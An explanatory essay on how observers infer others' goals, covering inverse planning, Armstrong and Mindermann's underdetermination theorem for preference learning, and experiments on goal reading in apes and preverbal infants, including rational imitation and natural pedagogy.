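# How speech, direct address and teaching settle intentions that behaviour leaves ambiguous

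## What does behaviour leave open about what someone wants?

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. Adults do this all day, mostly without noticing, and several disciplines have built formal accounts of it. Psychologists use them to explain how people understand one another. Economists estimate preferences from past choices to predict how people would respond to changes such as a new tax. Computer scientists call the task inverse reinforcement learning, and some hope it will lead to a value learner, a machine that tries to learn what people want in order to act on those wants.

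We can learn what someone wants by watching them, but people also announce their plans, explain themselves afterwards, call for attention and teach. When two observers agree about what a third person is trying to do, they may be relying on what they saw or on what somebody told them. To tell which, we need some idea of how much they could have learned from the behaviour alone.

### One walk, three unknowns

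A woman is walking down the street when she stops, turns and runs back the way she came. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) opens with this case and suggests that she may have posted a letter and rushed off to her next errand, or changed her mind about where she was going. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) gives another possibility, that she is crazy. Her movements fit all of these explanations.

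In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) put a similar puzzle to 31 people. On a simple map, a character called Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, comes close to a donut shop on the way, turns in and eats there. Another branch of the same donut chain is nearer to her starting point, so her route looks inefficient whichever meal she wanted. Asked to explain the walk in their own words, some participants wrote that she preferred the farther donut shop, others that she did not know about the nearer one, and others that she had meant to eat at the café but could not resist the donuts.

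Each of these answers fills in a different unknown: what Alice wants, what she believes, or how well she plans. What we can infer about one unknown also depends on the others. On a second walk, Alice takes a long way round to the café, past a noodle shop that is closed. The detour suggests a strong liking for noodles if she was confident that the shop was open, but it is no evidence about her taste for noodles if she knew it was closed.

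To predict what Alice will do, an observer also needs to know what she believes. She may go to the farther shop because she prefers it or because she has never heard of the nearer branch, and only in the second case will seeing a map change her route. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a formal account of how past behaviour only partly identifies an agent's model of the world, which limits what an observer can predict when circumstances change.

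An agent's *policy* is what it would do in each situation, and observing the agent could reveal at most this. A *reward function* describes numerically what the agent wants. A *planner* is the process, rational or not, that turns those wants into the policy. False beliefs count as part of the planner because they help determine which actions a given want leads to. Alice's case is one of *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well.

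### The inverse planning rule

The standard formal account treats goal inference as planning run backwards. A planner takes a goal and produces actions; *inverse planning* infers a goal by asking which goal would make the observed action a sensible plan. The rule is an application of Bayes' theorem:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability that the person has a certain goal, given what they did. P(goal) is how likely that goal seemed beforehand. P(action | goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to act in this way. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer multiplies these last two probabilities for every candidate goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

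To estimate P(action | goal), an observer has to make an assumption about how people get from goals to actions. According to *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), the observer can estimate it "by imagining the agent's planning process". Baker and colleagues assume an agent who usually takes the efficient route but sometimes strays. In their model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value for reaching the goal, and a parameter β sets how consistently the agent chooses the best option.

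An example with invented numbers shows how much the inference depends on the assumed planner, even when the action and the prior stay the same. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Alice wants donuts and that she wants the café, and then sees her turn into the donut shop. If people do what they want nine times in ten, the probability that she wanted donuts rises to 90%. Now suppose that people who want the café still give in eight times in ten when donuts are close, while donut lovers turn in nine times in ten. The probability is then only 53%, so her action is little evidence of what she wanted. If people instead do the opposite of what they want nine times in ten, the probability falls to 10%.

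The rule can do very well with a sensible planner. In the 2007 paper, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a figure moving through a maze with three marked goals, and asked them at various points which goal it was heading for. The predictions of the best model, which allowed for changes of goal along the way, correlated at 0.98 with the averaged ratings. This is good evidence that people expect roughly efficient movement in mazes. The correlation does not measure how far the 16 agreed with one another, since it compares the model with their average. The experimenters had also told everyone in advance that the figures were intelligent aliens and that the letters on the screen marked the goals, so the instructions had already narrowed down much of what the movements left open.

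More elaborate models loosen the assumption without dropping it. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a model that infers goals and beliefs together but still needs a formula for how an agent picks an action from its beliefs and goal. Evans and colleagues allow for agents who give in to temptation, but they write that weakness into the planner themselves. Rawat and Rust's survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports that economics and machine learning both infer preferences by assuming that people maximise expected reward. This often works well enough. The survey cites a study that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

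Even when the planner is known, behaviour does not fully determine what an agent wants. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that behaviour identifies a reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential". Roughly, one can add a bonus for arriving at any state and subtract the same amount on departure, adjusted for delay, without changing the agent's choices. The ambiguity is much greater when the planner is also unknown.

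### Any want fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, start with an observer who knows a person's whole policy and can already predict every action, so further watching would add nothing. The observer must still split the policy into a planner and a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner p and a reward function R *compatible* if applying p to R yields the observed policy π, written p(R) = π.

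Their theorem is that for every policy and every reward function there is a planner that makes the two compatible. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs the policy π whatever reward function it is given. Observing π therefore doesn't restrict the reward function at all, and it rules out only planners that cannot produce π for any reward function.

Alice's walk can be reduced to two junctions. At the first, she chooses the café over the nearer donut shop. At the second, beside the farther donut shop, she turns in instead of walking on. These two choices make up her entire policy in this example. The table compares the ordinary reading of her walk with the three *degenerate pairs* that Armstrong and Mindermann construct.

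| Pair | Planner | Reward function | Resulting picture of Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | Heads for the better meal, gives in when donuts are close | Café high, donuts somewhat lower | She wanted the café and slipped |
| Indifferent | Outputs "towards the café, then turn in" for any reward function | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step she took, 0 for each alternative | She wanted exactly what she did, at every step |
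| Reversed | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each step she took, 0 for each alternative | She hated every step and always chose the worst |

The pairs fit Alice's choices. At each junction the greedy planner compares 1 with 0 and takes the 1, while the reversed planner compares −1 with 0 and takes the −1, and both arrive at the step Alice took. Adding a thousand more junctions would not distinguish the pairs, because each new choice just adds another entry to the planner or to the reward function.

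The four rows predict Alice's behaviour equally well, but they imply different ways to help her. On the ordinary reading, a useful machine would suggest a route to the café that avoids the donuts. On the greedy reading it should leave her alone, and on the reversed reading it should stop her from doing nearly everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the risk by *regret*, the gap between the reward a course of action earns and the most it was possible to earn. Whatever a machine does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that it cannot rule out.

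The ambiguity in this result differs from those researchers already knew about. One of those is harmless, because doubling every reward doesn't change a person's order of preference. Others disappear once an observer has watched a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments, but no number of environments is enough if the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

### Why simple explanations do not rescue the inference

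The natural reply is that the degenerate pairs are silly and that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, would rule them out. Scientists, after all, manage to choose among the endless theories that fit their data. To examine this reply, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing.

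By that measure the silly pairs do very well. For any pair that fits Alice, one short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function produces her policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The indifferent pair adds only an instruction to ignore the reward and a reward of zero. The greedy pair adds a reward of 1 for following the policy and an instruction to pick the action with the highest reward. The reversed pair is the greedy pair with some minus signs added. All three are therefore close to the minimum complexity. An appendix to the paper argues that counting the program's running time as well as its length does not change this result much.

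The same trick works on sensible explanations. Suppose we reverse every want in the best account anyone could give of Alice, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever wants it is given. The new account predicts the same behaviour and is only a couple of symbols longer, so choosing the simpler explanation barely helps us distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

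The paper also claims that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so that Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer, but the support for this claim is weaker. A faithful planner would have to specify every human bias and its strength. One example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, shifts what people will pay for goods. The planner would need to record why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The line between a bias and a taste also varies between cultures, between individuals and within one person over time, which suggests that drawing it requires information the policy does not contain.

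One objection is that human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that generates it might include something like real wants and a real planning process. The sensible pair would then be slightly shorter than the degenerate pairs, which have to contain the policy and so could not be shorter than that program. Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove otherwise, and they call their claim a conjecture and most of its support qualitative. But the objection does little to rule out the reversed twin. Program length also depends on the programming language, so a different language could erase a lead of a few symbols. The theorem and the near-tie between wants and their opposites are enough to make simplicity a poor guide here, whether or not the conjecture is true.

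### Why, then, do people agree?

Human observers face the same ambiguity as machines, yet people constantly judge one another's goals and often agree about them. They also often agree about when someone is being irrational. Hardly anyone who watched Alice would conclude that she hated every step. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions that cannot be derived from observed behaviour and that favour one pairing of planner and reward function over another that yields the same policy. An example would be "People do not generally aim at the opposite of what they want."

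How much observers agree about what someone wants depends on what they know. Evans and colleagues told 120 people that the character knew the area, and showed them earlier walks that suggested a taste for the vegetarian café. They gave their highest ratings to explanations involving temptation. In another experiment, 50 people saw three walks, two ending at the donut chain and one at the café, and had to say which the character preferred. Only 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, which is close to an even split.

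A rival explanation for the agreement starts from how people usually learn one another's reasons. In *The Narrative Practice Hypothesis*, the philosopher Hutto holds that the most reliable way to learn why someone acted is to get the story "directly from the horse's mouth". He thinks onlookers' guesses are seldom right, and are worst in the puzzling cases where people most need an explanation. He presents this as a truism about daily life, not an experimental finding. His point concerns *testimony*, which is what someone learns from another person's words, here mainly about the speaker's own goals. If Alice says over lunch, "I was going to the café, but I gave in," her friend has testimony about Alice's goal.

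Two other sources of information are less explicit. An *ostensive cue* is a signal that tells someone they are being addressed. For example, if Alice calls her friend's name and catches his eye before she points at a shop window, he understands that she is pointing for him. A *pedagogical demonstration* is an action chosen to show an observer something, not just to get a result. For example, a father might tie a shoelace slowly, with oversized loops, to show his daughter how to do it, even though a quick knot would hold the shoe just as well.

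With these in hand, the rival explanation runs as follows.

1. People often agree about one another's goals and irrationalities.
2. In ordinary life they seldom have to work these out from behaviour alone. Mostly somebody has told them, whether the person who acted, a bystander, or the adults who taught them as children what such actions are for.
3. Observers who have heard the same things would tend to agree even if none of them could infer a goal from behaviour alone.
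4. So the fact that people agree says little about how well they infer goals from behaviour, or about which assumptions such an inference would need.

Speech is also behaviour, so it is unclear whether testimony escapes the theorem or only gives observers more behaviour to interpret. Premise 2 is also weakest for apes and preverbal infants, because people cannot explain their reasons to them. These observers must use some other means to recognise any goals they can.

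## What goals can apes and preverbal infants read from action alone?

Adults have often heard other people explain themselves, so it is hard to know how well they would read goals from action alone. If apes and preverbal infants can tell what someone is trying to do, at least some goal inference does not depend on testimony.

Early tests of apes were discouraging. In 1978 Premack and Woodruff showed one language-trained chimpanzee pictures of people struggling with problems, such as a shuttered door, and let her choose among pictures of possible solutions, such as a key. She did reasonably well, but as Tomasello (2022) points out in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, she may have just associated keys with doors. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) recall that another team presented evidence for that explanation, also in 1978. Povinelli and colleagues later found that chimpanzees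 showed no preference between a person who had spilled their juice by accident and one who had poured it onto the floor on purpose. In a 1997 book, Tomasello and Call concluded that there was no solid evidence that nonhuman primates understood anyone's intentions. Tomasello has since changed his mind because of experiments that he and others ran over the next 25 years.

### Unwilling or unable

Call, Hare and colleagues (2004), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, had a person pass food to a chimpanzee through a glass panel several times and then, on some trials, fail to pass it. The person was either unwilling, and stared at the food, ate it or teased the chimpanzee with it, or unable, and tried to hand it over without success. Each of the three unwilling acts was matched with two unable ones, in which the food moved in much the same way and the person looked in much the same direction. Teasing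 was matched with a fumble, in which the food fell and rolled back, and with an attempt to push the food through a hole that was too small.

Without any training, the chimpanzees were more impatient and left the testing station earlier when a person was unwilling to give them food than when the person fumbled it. They reacted to teasing much as they did to a person who ate the food, even though teasing looks more like fumbling. A chimpanzee that went by appearances should have treated teasing and fumbling alike.

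Human infants pass a similar test before they can talk. In *Unwilling versus unable*, Behne, Carpenter and colleagues had a woman hand toys to infants and sometimes fail. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months reacted with more impatience when she was unwilling than when she was unable. Six-month-olds showed no such difference.

Subjects may be able to pass this test without reading goals, though. Canteloup and Meunier tried it on 15 monkeys in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable': Tonkean macaques' understanding of human goal-directed actions*, where the unwilling experimenter moved a raisin back and forth near a feeding hole. After errors were found in the statistics, Canteloup and Meunier (2019) published a *Correction* with new analyses. The monkeys grabbed at the food more when the experimenter was unwilling, and begged more when she was unable or distracted. They may have read her goals, or they may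 simply grab when food looks within reach and beg when it doesn't, which they could do without understanding what she wanted.

The evidence that apes distinguish accidental from intentional actions is weaker. In 1998 Call and Tomasello let chimpanzees and orangutans choose between an object that a person had marked on purpose and one marked by accident, but the results were questionable. Tomasello also cites a study in which chimpanzees copied a person's intentional actions rather than accidental ones, but it involved only three animals, all young and raised by humans.

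### One movement, two goals

Someone who teases moves a little differently from someone who fumbles, and apes might respond to that difference. Tomasello describes two experiments by Buttelmann and colleagues that rule this out by keeping the movement the same and changing only what came before it.

In one condition, a person sat on a stool and fed a chimpanzee. Another bucket, from which the chimpanzee had also received food, stood some metres away. When the person stood up and turned towards that bucket, chimpanzees usually rushed there first. In the other condition, just before the person stood up, a call came from a walkie-talkie that lay in the same direction as the bucket, or somebody threw the person a clipboard that landed short. The person then stood and turned as before, but the chimpanzees stayed where they were for longer. They seem to have expected the person to fetch the walkie-talkie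 or the clipboard.

The inverse planning rule shows why this is a good test. People stand up the same way to fetch food as to fetch a walkie-talkie, so P(action | goal) is the same for both goals. Any difference in which goal is inferred must come from P(goal), how likely each goal seemed beforehand. The call from the walkie-talkie changed P(goal).

In the other experiment, all four species of great ape watched a person twirl a piece of metal on top of a box that held food. The apes waited longer for the food if they had earlier seen the person fiddle with the locks of other boxes and then open them than if they had seen the person fiddle with locks and then take food from a pocket.

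Apes also form expectations about which object a person is trying to get. In *Great Apes Generate Goal-Based Action Predictions*, Kano and Call showed 22 apes a film of a hand that repeatedly grasped one of two objects. The objects then swapped positions, and the hand began to reach between them. The apes looked ahead to the object the hand had grasped before, in its new position. When a mechanical claw made the same movements, they made no prediction.

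### Copying and helping

Buttelmann, Carpenter and colleagues (2007), in *Enculturated chimpanzees imitate rationally*, tested chimpanzees that had grown up among people. A man operated six devices in odd ways, by pressing them with his forehead or foot or by sitting on them, sometimes with his hands free and sometimes with them full. The chimpanzees copied the odd method more often when his hands were free. One explanation is that they understood he had to use the odd method when his hands were full, and inferred that he had some reason to choose it when they were free. Gergely, Bekkering and Király had reported the same pattern in human infants in 2002.

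It is doubtful how far this extends to other apes. In a related test, apes raised by their mothers watched a person choose a tool either freely or when another tool was out of reach. According to Tomasello, only the orangutans took account of the constraint.

Copying can also show whether an observer recognises a goal that nobody reaches. Meltzoff (1995) let 18-month-olds watch an adult try to pull apart a small toy dumbbell and fail each time. When the children got the toy, they usually pulled it apart, though they had never seen it come apart. They seldom did so after watching a mechanical device make similar movements. Children of this age already know some words, so this result is weaker evidence about preverbal infants than results from the first year of life.

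Helping requires acting on another's goal as well as reading it. In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, a man either stretched an arm through the bars towards a stick or just sat looking at it. He could not reach the stick, but the chimpanzee could easily fetch it. Tomasello counts this among the studies in which chimpanzees often worked out what a person was trying to get and helped.

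In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) made a person's goal depend on what he believed. They taught 34 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans to unlock two boxes. An experimenter then put an object into one box, and an assistant moved it to the other and locked both. The experimenter either watched the move or was out of the room. In both conditions, he then tugged at the first box, now empty, and pushed both boxes towards the ape.

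If the experimenter missed the object being moved, he presumably wants the object, so it would help to unlock the box that now holds it. If he saw the move, he must want the empty box open for some other reason. The apes chose the box with the object in 76.5% of trials when he had missed the move and in 53.1% when he had watched it. They got a grape whichever box they chose, so the reward didn't teach them which one to choose.

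A simpler explanation is that apes expect anyone who doesn't know where an object is to be looking for it. To test this, the team ran a second study with 29 of the apes. When the experimenter had left before the object went into any box, the apes chose at random, picking the box with the object 50.1% of the time. When he had seen it go into one box but missed its later move, they picked the box with the object 72.0% of the time.

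This is good evidence that apes take account of what a person has seen when they work out what he wants. It is weaker evidence that they understand false beliefs, because an ape could respond the same way by assuming that people look for things where they last saw them. Tomasello, a co-author of the study, still called the question of belief controversial in 2022. The experimenter also called the apes by name and made a helpless gesture, so his tugging was not their only clue.

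### What a longer look measures

Young infants cannot perform tasks such as unlocking boxes, so most of the evidence about them comes from how long they look at events. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* describes the usual procedure. An infant watches the same event repeatedly until the infant loses interest, which psychologists call *habituation*. The experimenter then shows two variations, one that fits the expectation the infant is thought to have formed and one that violates it. If infants look longer at the violation, they can tell the two events apart, and researchers usually conclude that they had the expectation.

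The best-known example is Woodward's 1998 experiment, the starting point for *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023). Infants of 6 and 9 months watched a person reach for one of two objects, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. After the objects changed places, infants looked longer when she reached left for the ball than when she reached right for the bear. If they had remembered only where the hand went, they should have looked longer at the reach to the right.

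Gergely, Csibra and colleagues (1995) tested whether infants expect efficient movement. In experiments of this kind, infants watch a figure jump over a barrier to reach a target. The barrier then disappears, and the figure either goes straight to the target or makes the same jump as before. Infants look longer at the jump, which is now unnecessary, even though they have seen it before and the straight path is new to them. As Liu (2021) summarises it, infants expect agents to go around an obstacle when there is one and otherwise to move directly to their goals. Baker and colleagues built a similar assumption into their model of adult observers. The review *When shapes are more than shapes* cites similar evidence from infant chimpanzees.

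### Effort as a clue to value

Woodward's result concerns which object a person is after. It does not show whether infants have any idea how much she wants it. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, studied this with 80 infants and a simple model of choice:

U = R − C

R is the reward of reaching a goal, C is the cost of the action needed to reach it, and U is R minus C. An agent that maximises U will act only if the reward exceeds the cost.

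In the first experiment, an animated circle could visit a square or a triangle, but a barrier dropped into its path. It jumped a low barrier to reach the square and turned back from a medium one. For the triangle, it jumped the medium barrier and turned back from a high one. The medium barrier was therefore worth jumping for the triangle but not for the square:

R(triangle) > C(medium) > R(square)

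The circle reached the two shapes equally often, so counting its choices would not reveal a preference. In the test, both shapes were equally easy to reach. Infants looked for 28.4 seconds on average when the circle chose the square and 21.8 seconds when it chose the triangle, as if they had expected it to prefer the triangle.

Jumps over high barriers are also longer and faster, so infants might have been tracking those features instead of effort. The second experiment therefore used ramps of different steepness, and the third used gaps of different widths. The differences were in the same direction, at 30.9 against 27.1 seconds for the ramps and 23.1 against 17.5 for the gaps. The three experiments individually gave p-values between 0.015 and 0.019, but the pooled result was much stronger (p < 0.001). Liu and colleagues also compared their model with simpler ones that used only effort,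 only rewards or particular visible cues, and only the full model accounted for all the findings.

In the third experiment, infants first saw a ball roll into each gap and shatter, so they may have thought a wide gap was dangerous as well as tiring to jump. *Dangerous Ground* separates danger from effort by having an agent make identical jumps over trenches of different depths, and reports that one-year-olds are sensitive to the danger. Either way, infants would be judging how much an agent wants something by what it puts up with.

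Infants assume that an agent takes more trouble over what it wants more, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. An agent with the planner reversed would take the most trouble over what it wanted least, and its behaviour would look the same. Infants evidently don't consider this possibility, and nobody can have explained to them why they shouldn't. Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants are born with the assumption or learn it from watching others or from their own efforts.

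### Which infant findings hold up?

Critics have long complained that looking times are too noisy to support such conclusions. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months, some about physical objects and others about agents. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds (roughly 25%) longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one. The effect was small, at 0.29 standard deviations, but it was in the predicted direction in 62 of the 76 studies.

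Researchers may have published their successes more readily than their failures. One test showed signs of this bias, and another did not. Correcting for it reduces the effect to 0.17 or 0.23, depending on the method.

Looking times reflect something besides visual novelty, despite the complaint that infants simply look at whatever is new. If that complaint were right, the same factors should influence looking at new sights and at unexpected events, but Kunin and colleagues found that they did not. Infants who lost interest quickly in the repeated event later paid more attention to new sights, but no more to unexpected events. The pooled analysis doesn't identify what else looking times reflect. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds and how to study them*, list surprise, interest, confusion and preference as possible meanings of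 a longer look, and say that experiments can rarely tell them apart.

One paper reviews ten years of ManyBabies, a consortium in which many laboratories run the same infant experiment. The consortium's first project confirmed that infants prefer the sing-song speech adults use with babies. The next three gave null results or the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. One of them, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), tested whether toddlers' eye movements differ when they watch an agent who knows something and one who does not.

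In earlier studies, infants watched a character struggle up a hill while a helper pushed it up or a hinderer pushed it down, and they then preferred the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca et al., 2025), a replication across 37 laboratories, found that 49.34% of the 567 infants analysed preferred the helper, about what chance would produce. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* pools 181 results from several kinds of scene and still puts the preference at 64%, but studies with more infants found smaller effects.

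This failure is only limited evidence against goal reading, because an infant could understand that the climber wants to reach the top and not care who helps it get there. There is stronger evidence that infants expect efficient movement. In a 2025 paper, *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, 24 infants aged 12 months looked longer when a character took a needless detour to an object than when it went straight there. The data were 324 times as likely if infants had this expectation as if they did not (a Bayes factor of 324). *Better Together* reports a smaller difference at 14 months, when infants looked for 10.3 seconds at an action that took needless effort and 8.1 seconds at an easy one. Both studies are small, and each comes from a single laboratory. Kunin and colleagues' pooled analysis of older experiments gives broader support, but it cannot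 replace repeating one of those experiments in dozens of laboratories.

Results also depend on the measure. An eye tracker can record whether infants look at the goal before the hand arrives, and these predictive looks do not always match looking times. Eye-tracking studies of reaches like Woodward's have had mixed results.

### Goals or rules of behaviour?

Even a reliable result can have more than one explanation. Suppose a chimpanzee has learned, over years in a zoo, that people who stand up after a sudden noise walk towards the noise. It could then predict where a person will go without any idea of what the person wants. Povinelli, the psychologist behind the spilled-juice study, has made this kind of objection for decades. An ape can learn about a person's goal only from what it sees and hears, and it could connect those same sights and sounds directly with what people usually do next.

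Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an observer can predict what someone will do without working out what that person wants, so an ape's correct prediction doesn't by itself show that it has attributed a goal. Experimenters can, however, test apes in situations for which the apes are unlikely to have learned a rule.

Some of the experiments above are fairly hard to explain by rules about behaviour alone. A chimpanzee in the unwilling-or-unable test would need separate rules for staring, eating, teasing and each kind of failure, while a single idea of what the person wants would cover them all. The walkie-talkie experiment rules out any rule based only on how the person stood up. The chimpanzee could still be using a rule about standing up after a noise, but the thrown clipboard makes this less likely, because the chimpanzee would need another rule for things that land short.

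Tomasello describes a study by Karg and colleagues of what chimpanzees know about seeing. The chimpanzees first discovered that they could see through the lid of one box but not the lid of another. The experimenters then turned the boxes so that both lids looked opaque from where the chimpanzees sat, while a human competitor looked in from the original angle. The chimpanzees avoided the food that the human could see. To do this, they had to rely on their own earlier experience of looking through the lid. A rule learned from watching people would not easily explain this choice.

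This result concerns what others see, though, not what they want. A similar test for goals would give the observer a new experience of trying to do something, then check whether the observer used that experience to interpret someone else. Work with human infants comes closest. Three-month-olds don't yet reach for objects and, according to Liu, are unsure whether reaching is intentional. Psychologists have given them such experience with "sticky mittens", which toys stick to so that infants can pick them up, and infants with this training treat a reach as goal-directed. But infants may not need experience of their own. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* argues that they can work out the goals of reaches they cannot yet perform.

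Tomasello thinks it is largely settled that apes understand others as having goals, and he reports a general consensus on this among researchers on animal cognition. Povinelli reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Looking back on his book *Folk Physics for Apes* after twenty years, he writes that his earlier optimism about detecting higher-order thought in animals by experiment "requires considerable dampening".

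The evidence favours Tomasello, at least on simple goals. Defenders of the rule-based account have to add another rule for each new experiment, often after the result is in, while the assumption that apes recognise goals predicted many of the results beforehand. Simplicity is also a better guide here than it was to what Alice wanted, because the competing accounts of her walk agreed about everything she would ever do, whereas an ape that had only learned rules should not know what to do when a situation is new enough.

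### How far the reading goes

The goals in these experiments were simple, and the experimenters had limited the options to two. Woodward's infants saw two toys, Liu and colleagues' infants saw two shapes, and the apes in the helping task had two boxes to unlock. The person who stood up was going either to a bucket or towards a noise. Everyday behaviour usually has more possible goals.

The goal is usually a visible object, and both apes and infants struggle when it is not. In the helping task, the apes chose at chance when the experimenter tugged at a box despite knowing it was empty. Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) suggest that wanting to open an empty box may have been too hard a goal to recognise. Human infants of 16 months also chose at chance in this condition, while 18-month-olds succeeded. *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* notes that infants do not typically see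 a reach into empty space as having a goal, even when they see it repeatedly.

Chimpanzees can work out which tool a companion needs, but this depends on seeing the companion's task. *Inferential Communication* describes an experiment in which one chimpanzee held out a hand and another chose a tool to give it. The helper picked the right tool when it could see the task and picked at random when it could not.

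Infants also seem to expect people to be more consistent than people are. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors* (2026) cites a finding by Duh and Wang that 14-month-olds could attribute a goal to someone who switched between objects only if her first three actions were on the same object. *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* (2026) argues that infants assume a single agent does not pursue contrary goals. In its experiments, infants watched one hand stop another from reaching a toy block. This assumption would help infants interpret most behaviour, but it would mislead them about Alice, who went for the donuts even though she wanted the café.

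Goals that concern another person's goals are even harder to read from action. The infants in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* understood where a character was heading, but a companion experiment found no sign that 12-month-olds saw a helper as trying to make things easier for that character.

A few results come closer to showing that infants or apes can read lasting preferences, reasons or values from action. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers...* reports that infants expect an agent to keep pursuing its object even when new ones appear. Infants studied by Liu and colleagues carried a ranking of two goals from one scene to the next, but both scenes took place in one short session. The chimpanzees that copied a man with free hands may have grasped that he had a reason for his choice of method, but only in the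 thin sense that he could have used another, unlike a man with full hands. *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions* (2026) makes the bolder claim that infants expect character to carry over from one situation to another, but the 160 participants in its first experiment were 12 to 24 months old, and many children of that age already understand a good deal of speech.

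None of these experiments shows an ape or a preverbal infant recognising an aim that extends beyond the immediate situation, such as saving food for next week, or a principle that explains a series of choices. If Alice eats at the vegetarian café because she objects to killing animals, an infant watching her walk there might well understand that she was heading for the café, but there is no evidence that it could work out why.

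## How do eye contact and direct address change what an action is taken to be for?

People teaching an infant usually catch its eye, say its name and then demonstrate the action slowly. In the 2000s, the psychologists Csibra and Gergely proposed that human infants come prepared to learn from this kind of help, a theory they call *natural pedagogy*.

In *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy*, Mattos and Hinzen (2015) describe an infant who first notices a signal that someone is addressing it, and then expects that person to refer to something, for example by pointing. The infant tends to treat what follows as information about a whole kind of thing. On this account, if a father catches his daughter's eye and stirs his tea with a spoon, she should learn something about spoons, not just about his tea.

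Forgács (2024), in *Meaning as mentalization*, lists three signals that infants may recognise as ostensive from 4 or 5 months of age: eye contact, the sing-song speech adults use with babies, and responses that take turns with the infant's own. Turn-taking responses work even without a face. Tauzin and Gergely (2018), in *Communicative mind-reading in preverbal infants*, describe an earlier experiment in which a robot with no human features flashed and beeped in response to 10-month-olds' actions. When the robot then turned to one side, the infants looked that way too. They did not if the flashes and beeps had been unrelated to their actions.

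If the theory is right, direct address changes how an infant should apply the inverse planning rule, because it adds a possible goal, which is to show the infant something. A slow or awkward movement that is a poor way to get a result may still be a good way to teach.

### Why switch on a lamp with your head?

In 1988 Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who bent forward and lit up a box by touching it with her forehead. A week later, two thirds of them did the same, while none of the infants who hadn't seen it did. This is odd if infants expect people to act efficiently, because using their hands would have been easier.

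Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, repeated the test with 27 infants. The adult said she was cold and put a blanket round her shoulders. She then lit a lamp with her forehead, either while holding the blanket closed with both hands or with her hands free. A week later, 9 of the 13 infants who had seen her with her hands free copied the head touch, against 3 of the 14 who had seen her holding the blanket. The 2002 journal version gives these results as 69% and 21%. The conference paper gives 75% and 27%, which do not match its own counts. Of the 11 infants who had seen her holding the blanket and did not copy her, six pointed at her, often giggling, so they had not forgotten what she did.

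The team proposed that infants assumed the adult had a good reason for her odd method, an explanation like the one for the chimpanzees that copied a man with free hands. Király, Csibra and Gergely admit in *Beyond rational imitation* that this explanation, from their own earlier work, is hard to refute. Whether or not infants copied the head touch, the team concluded that they expected people to act rationally.

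They now proposed that infants copy an inefficient method because somebody is showing it to them. To test this, they repeated the experiment with 69 infants aged 14 months and varied whether the adult addressed them. In one version, she sat across the table, said the infant's name and made eye contact between demonstrations. In the other, the infant played on the floor with a parent about two metres away. The adult came in without looking at or speaking to the infant, and rang a buzzer to get its attention. She could see from a hidden light when the infant was watching. The infants got the lamp ten minutes later.

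| | Copied the head touch: adult's hands free | Copied the head touch: adult's hands full |
|---|---|---|
| Adult addressed the infant | 11 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Adult did not address the infant | 5 of 17 | 8 of 18 |

Whether the demonstrator's hands were free affected only the infants she addressed (p = 0.018). The two versions also differed in other ways, such as the distance and the toys on the floor, but infants watched her for about as long in both.

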